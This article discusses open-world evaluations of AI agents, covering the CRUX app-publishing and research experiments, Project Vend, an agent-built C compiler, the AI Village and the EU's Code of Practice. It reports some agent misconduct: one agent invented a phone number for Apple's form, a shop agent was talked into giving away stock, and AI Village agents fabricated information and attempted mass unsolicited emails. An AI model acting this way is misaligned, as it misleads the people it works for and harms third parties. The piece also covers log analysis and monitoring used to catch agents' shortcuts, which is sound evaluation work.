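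Testing every model with the same settings can also lower scores. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a disagreement over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, and the model scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and condensed older moves instead of losing them, the score rose to 38.3%. The benchmark's creators called the result useful but kept provider-specific settings out of their official scores because they want the same conditions for every company. Identical conditions are sensible for ranking models, but they can hide what a model does with settings that any paying customer could switch on.

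An open-world evaluation is meant to show what an agent can do at its best rather than to rank agents, so the aim is to raise the lower bound on a capability. Kapoor and colleagues think this gives early warning, because what agents can do only under favourable conditions may soon be common.

### CRUX 1: an agent publishes an iPhone app

The team runs such evaluations through its own project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Its first evaluation tested whether an agent could get an app into Apple's App Store. The team asked for a simple app because researchers had often tested agents' programming but paid much less attention to the paperwork of releasing software. The agent had to arrange signing certificates, write a privacy policy and put it online, prepare screenshots, fill in Apple's forms and answer the reviewers.

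The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw and gave it a virtual Mac with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would count any avoidable help.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but four of these were due to Apple's rules, the team's own safeguards or a scaffold crash. The avoidable one came when the agent couldn't find the developer account's login details, which the researchers had already provided. After a team member prompted it, the agent found a stored key in a hidden folder and carried on.

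Kapoor and colleagues call this a problem of memory management rather than a gap in capability, because the agent could still get into the account. That seems generous to the agent, since keeping track of information over several days is also a capability, and short benchmarks hardly test it.

The logs also showed two behaviors that nobody had set out to test. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, choosing one reserved for use in fiction. It had been willing to ask for help with the login details but didn't ask about the phone number. The researchers suspect that this was partly because they had told the agent that avoidable requests would count against it.

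The other surprise was that the agent cut its own running costs without being prompted. The whole run cost about $1,000, of which building and submitting the app took only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty, which cost $35 an hour. Partway through the wait, the agent handed the checks to subagents (helpers it can start for a single job) and began keeping shorter daily notes. The cost fell to $3 an hour. Ten days at the original rate would have cost about $8,400.

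The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshots have formatting errors, so Apple's approval is only a rough sign of quality. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because a spammer could do the set-up work once and then submit any number of apps.

### A shop, a compiler and a village

Kapoor and colleagues also describe ten projects by other people from between February 2025 and March 2026. In one of the best known, Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real stock and customers. The first version, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost a lot of money because it planned poorly, made up information and gave excessive discounts. Newer models later made a weekly profit, but journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* still talked the agent into giving away stock. A benchmark with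 questions about pricing would probably not have shown how easily customers could manipulate the agent.

Nicholas Carlini produced the C compiler by directing a team of Claude agents for two weeks in early 2026. It passed 99% of a demanding set of standard tests and could compile the Linux operating system. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from the standard compiler GCC with all optimisation switched off, and once the compiler had reached around 100,000 lines of code, fixing one bug tended to break something else. The first issue on its public tracker is titled "Hello world does not compile", which refers to the program that beginners traditionally write first. Enthusiasts and critics reached opposite verdicts because enthusiasts compared the compiler with what agents could do before, while critics compared it with what a good engineer would produce.

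In the AI Village, which the group AI Digest has run since April 2025, several agents each have a computer and share a group chat. They pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity or organising an event. The agents often made things up or got stuck in loops, and they tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Models from late 2025 did noticeably better.

Few people would have thought to test for some of these failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 80 hours stuck in one cave while playing a Pokémon game on a livestream. Most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours. However, most of these accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, and there has been little independent checking.

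### CRUX 2: agents as researchers

According to MINT Research, CRUX had published two evaluations by the end of July 2026 and was planning a new one every month or two. The second, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduced what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's authors grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent couldn't have memorised the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

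They did this with two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when tables of data have changed too much for a model to handle. For each, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented computing power and web access. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The finished papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

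The logs gave a fair idea of what went wrong. Both agents started with hypotheses that the human authors found reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent on the personas paper had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents had a subagent review their drafts, and it never accepted one in about fifteen rounds. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. They responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different approach.

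Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. This is odd because in CRUX 1 an agent cut its costs sensibly without prompting. Agents may be better at saving money than at judging when spending it would help, but there are too few runs, on jobs too different, to be sure.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also reports a repeat of one experiment, this time using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. Most of the failures recurred, but this agent had the opposite budget problem and spent all $3,000 in just over two days. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), another study of research agents, found that they can carry out practical ideas and sometimes reach competitive solutions, but genuine innovation is rare. The CRUX 2 team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research, so the rejections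 don't show what the best models of the time could do.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The organisers acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will soon automate its own development. They looked for collaborators who didn't all share that position, and want to add outright opponents of it to the core team in future. They have also published the expert reviews, so readers can check the verdicts.

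### Was any of this a new kind of skill?

It is easy to call a result unexpected or obvious after seeing it, so the CRUX 2 team asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. Most also expected the agents to cherry-pick their results, but the agents tended to give up attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. The rejections were less surprising, since the median estimate of the chance that a paper would get at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

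The table sorts the main findings. Only CRUX 2 has recorded predictions, so "unexpected" is a looser judgement for the others.

| Finding | Project | What kind of find |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an app almost unaided | CRUX 1 | Known skill, unexpected level |
| Cutting its own running costs | CRUX 1 | Known skill, unexpected level |
| Inventing a phone number | CRUX 1 | Behaviour |
| Losing track of login details | CRUX 1 | Failure |
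| Writing a working C compiler | Carlini | Known skill, unexpected level |
| Giving away stock under pressure | Project Vend | Failure |
| Attempting mass emails | AI Village | Behaviour |
| Repairing machines and running experiments | CRUX 2 | Known skill, unexpected level |
| Giving up unsupported claims | CRUX 2 | Behaviour |
| Abandoning good ideas too early | CRUX 2 | Failure |

None of these is a new kind of skill. The cost-cutting comes closest, because nobody had planned to test for it, but budgeting and delegation are familiar ideas. Part of it would also count as metacognition, because the agent noticed how its work was going and changed its method.

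Evaluators choose tasks that people already do, so most of the skills involved will already have names. An open-world evaluation can still reveal something that nobody had thought to look for. A benchmark that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app would have counted one success and missed both the phone number and the savings.

### What one run can establish

A single success is compatible with a very low success rate. If an agent succeeds on its only attempt, the usual 95% confidence limit rules out only success rates below 5%. An agent that succeeded 5% of the time would be useless to most customers. But a spammer could let it try 50 times, and its chance of at least one success would be

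1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 92%.

So it matters who will use the agent. Kapoor and colleagues accept that one success shows what is feasible but is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Where evaluators can afford it, they recommend also reporting success per dollar or over many attempts.

Kapoor and colleagues also concede that these evaluations can't rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Other teams may not be able to reproduce a run exactly, and the web changes between runs. They accept this trade-off because they think standardisation is part of why benchmarks measure the most capable agents poorly. They want both kinds of test, which seems right, since each makes up for weaknesses in the other.

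A failed run is harder to interpret, because the scaffold may be at fault. In CRUX 2, a software bug forced the agent to restart 14 times in one experiment and five times in the other, each time with only a short summary of its situation. Kirgis and colleagues report that the two runs failed in the same ways despite this difference, and that the second scaffold produced similar failures. The bug is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a better scaffold might still have helped.

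### Who reads the logs?

The logs of a long job can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, which would take one person about 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The CRUX 2 team spent over a hundred hours on its logs. To cover everything, evaluators need language models to do much of the reading.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that even imperfect log analysis provides valuable evidence at a reasonable cost. This is its reply to the objection that somebody then has to evaluate the model that reads the logs. It also argues that well-made benchmarks still need log analysis, because even the most careful designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find in a long task.

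Both replies are convincing for cheating, because a person can check any passage the model flags, but they are less convincing for unfamiliar skills. People can tell a model roughly what cheating looks like, but a model asked to flag anything remarkable may do no better than the one in Automated Capability Discovery, which was bad at picking out surprising results.

Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of CRUX 1 so that others could search them for anything the team had overlooked. Public logs could be especially useful for finding unnamed skills. Psychologists collected data on confidence decades before anyone had a concept of metacognition, and later researchers could reinterpret those results. Someone with a new concept could likewise return to an old log and find examples that its first readers missed.

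But those first readers still have to describe what they see. The CRUX 2 researchers read the same logs and disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or suffered from "epistemic lock-in", meaning that they couldn't let go of an early conclusion. The researchers attribute this disagreement to a lack of consensus about what the terms mean. If experts can't agree on what to call a failure, they could easily mistake a new skill for one that already has a name.

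### Six recommendations for reporting

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every earlier open-world evaluation had left out something that readers needed to judge it. They make six recommendations.

1. State which capability the evaluation measures and what a success would show. Some of the argument over the C compiler arose because it was good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but much weaker evidence that they produce professional software.
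2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they do so. Otherwise the agent may get credit for human work.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them, so that others can check the conclusions and look for things the first readers missed.
4. Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent that flags anything odd. The CRUX team discovered the invented phone number only when it reviewed the logs later.
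5. Do dry runs first, to find faults in the set-up before they spoil the main test.
6. Report what the run cost, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have got further.

Evaluators can follow the first recommendation and still do exploratory evaluation, which starts without a list of skills. CRUX 1 had a clear criterion for success, whether the app was available in the App Store at the end, but its most interesting findings came from parts of the log unrelated to that criterion.

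### Open-ended testing in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now calls for some exploratory testing of this kind. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter agree to include open-ended testing in their model evaluations, to look for unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities, or emergent properties. They may choose methods that suit the model and the risk, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds that these methods will often have to be at least state of the art.

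This testing is meant to assess systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company could therefore comply without looking for overlooked skills that seem harmless, even though an evaluator may not know in advance which skills are harmless.

The Code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and that the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began only on August 2, 2026. The people who drafted the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website.

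Signatories send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and must publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how companies carry out the open-ended testing or what it has found. Public reporting is uneven even for elicitation, which is easier to specify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' disclosures about elicitation. One developer described its scaffolds and tools and gave its agents up to 50 attempts at some tasks, while the entries for several others read "Not Mentioned".
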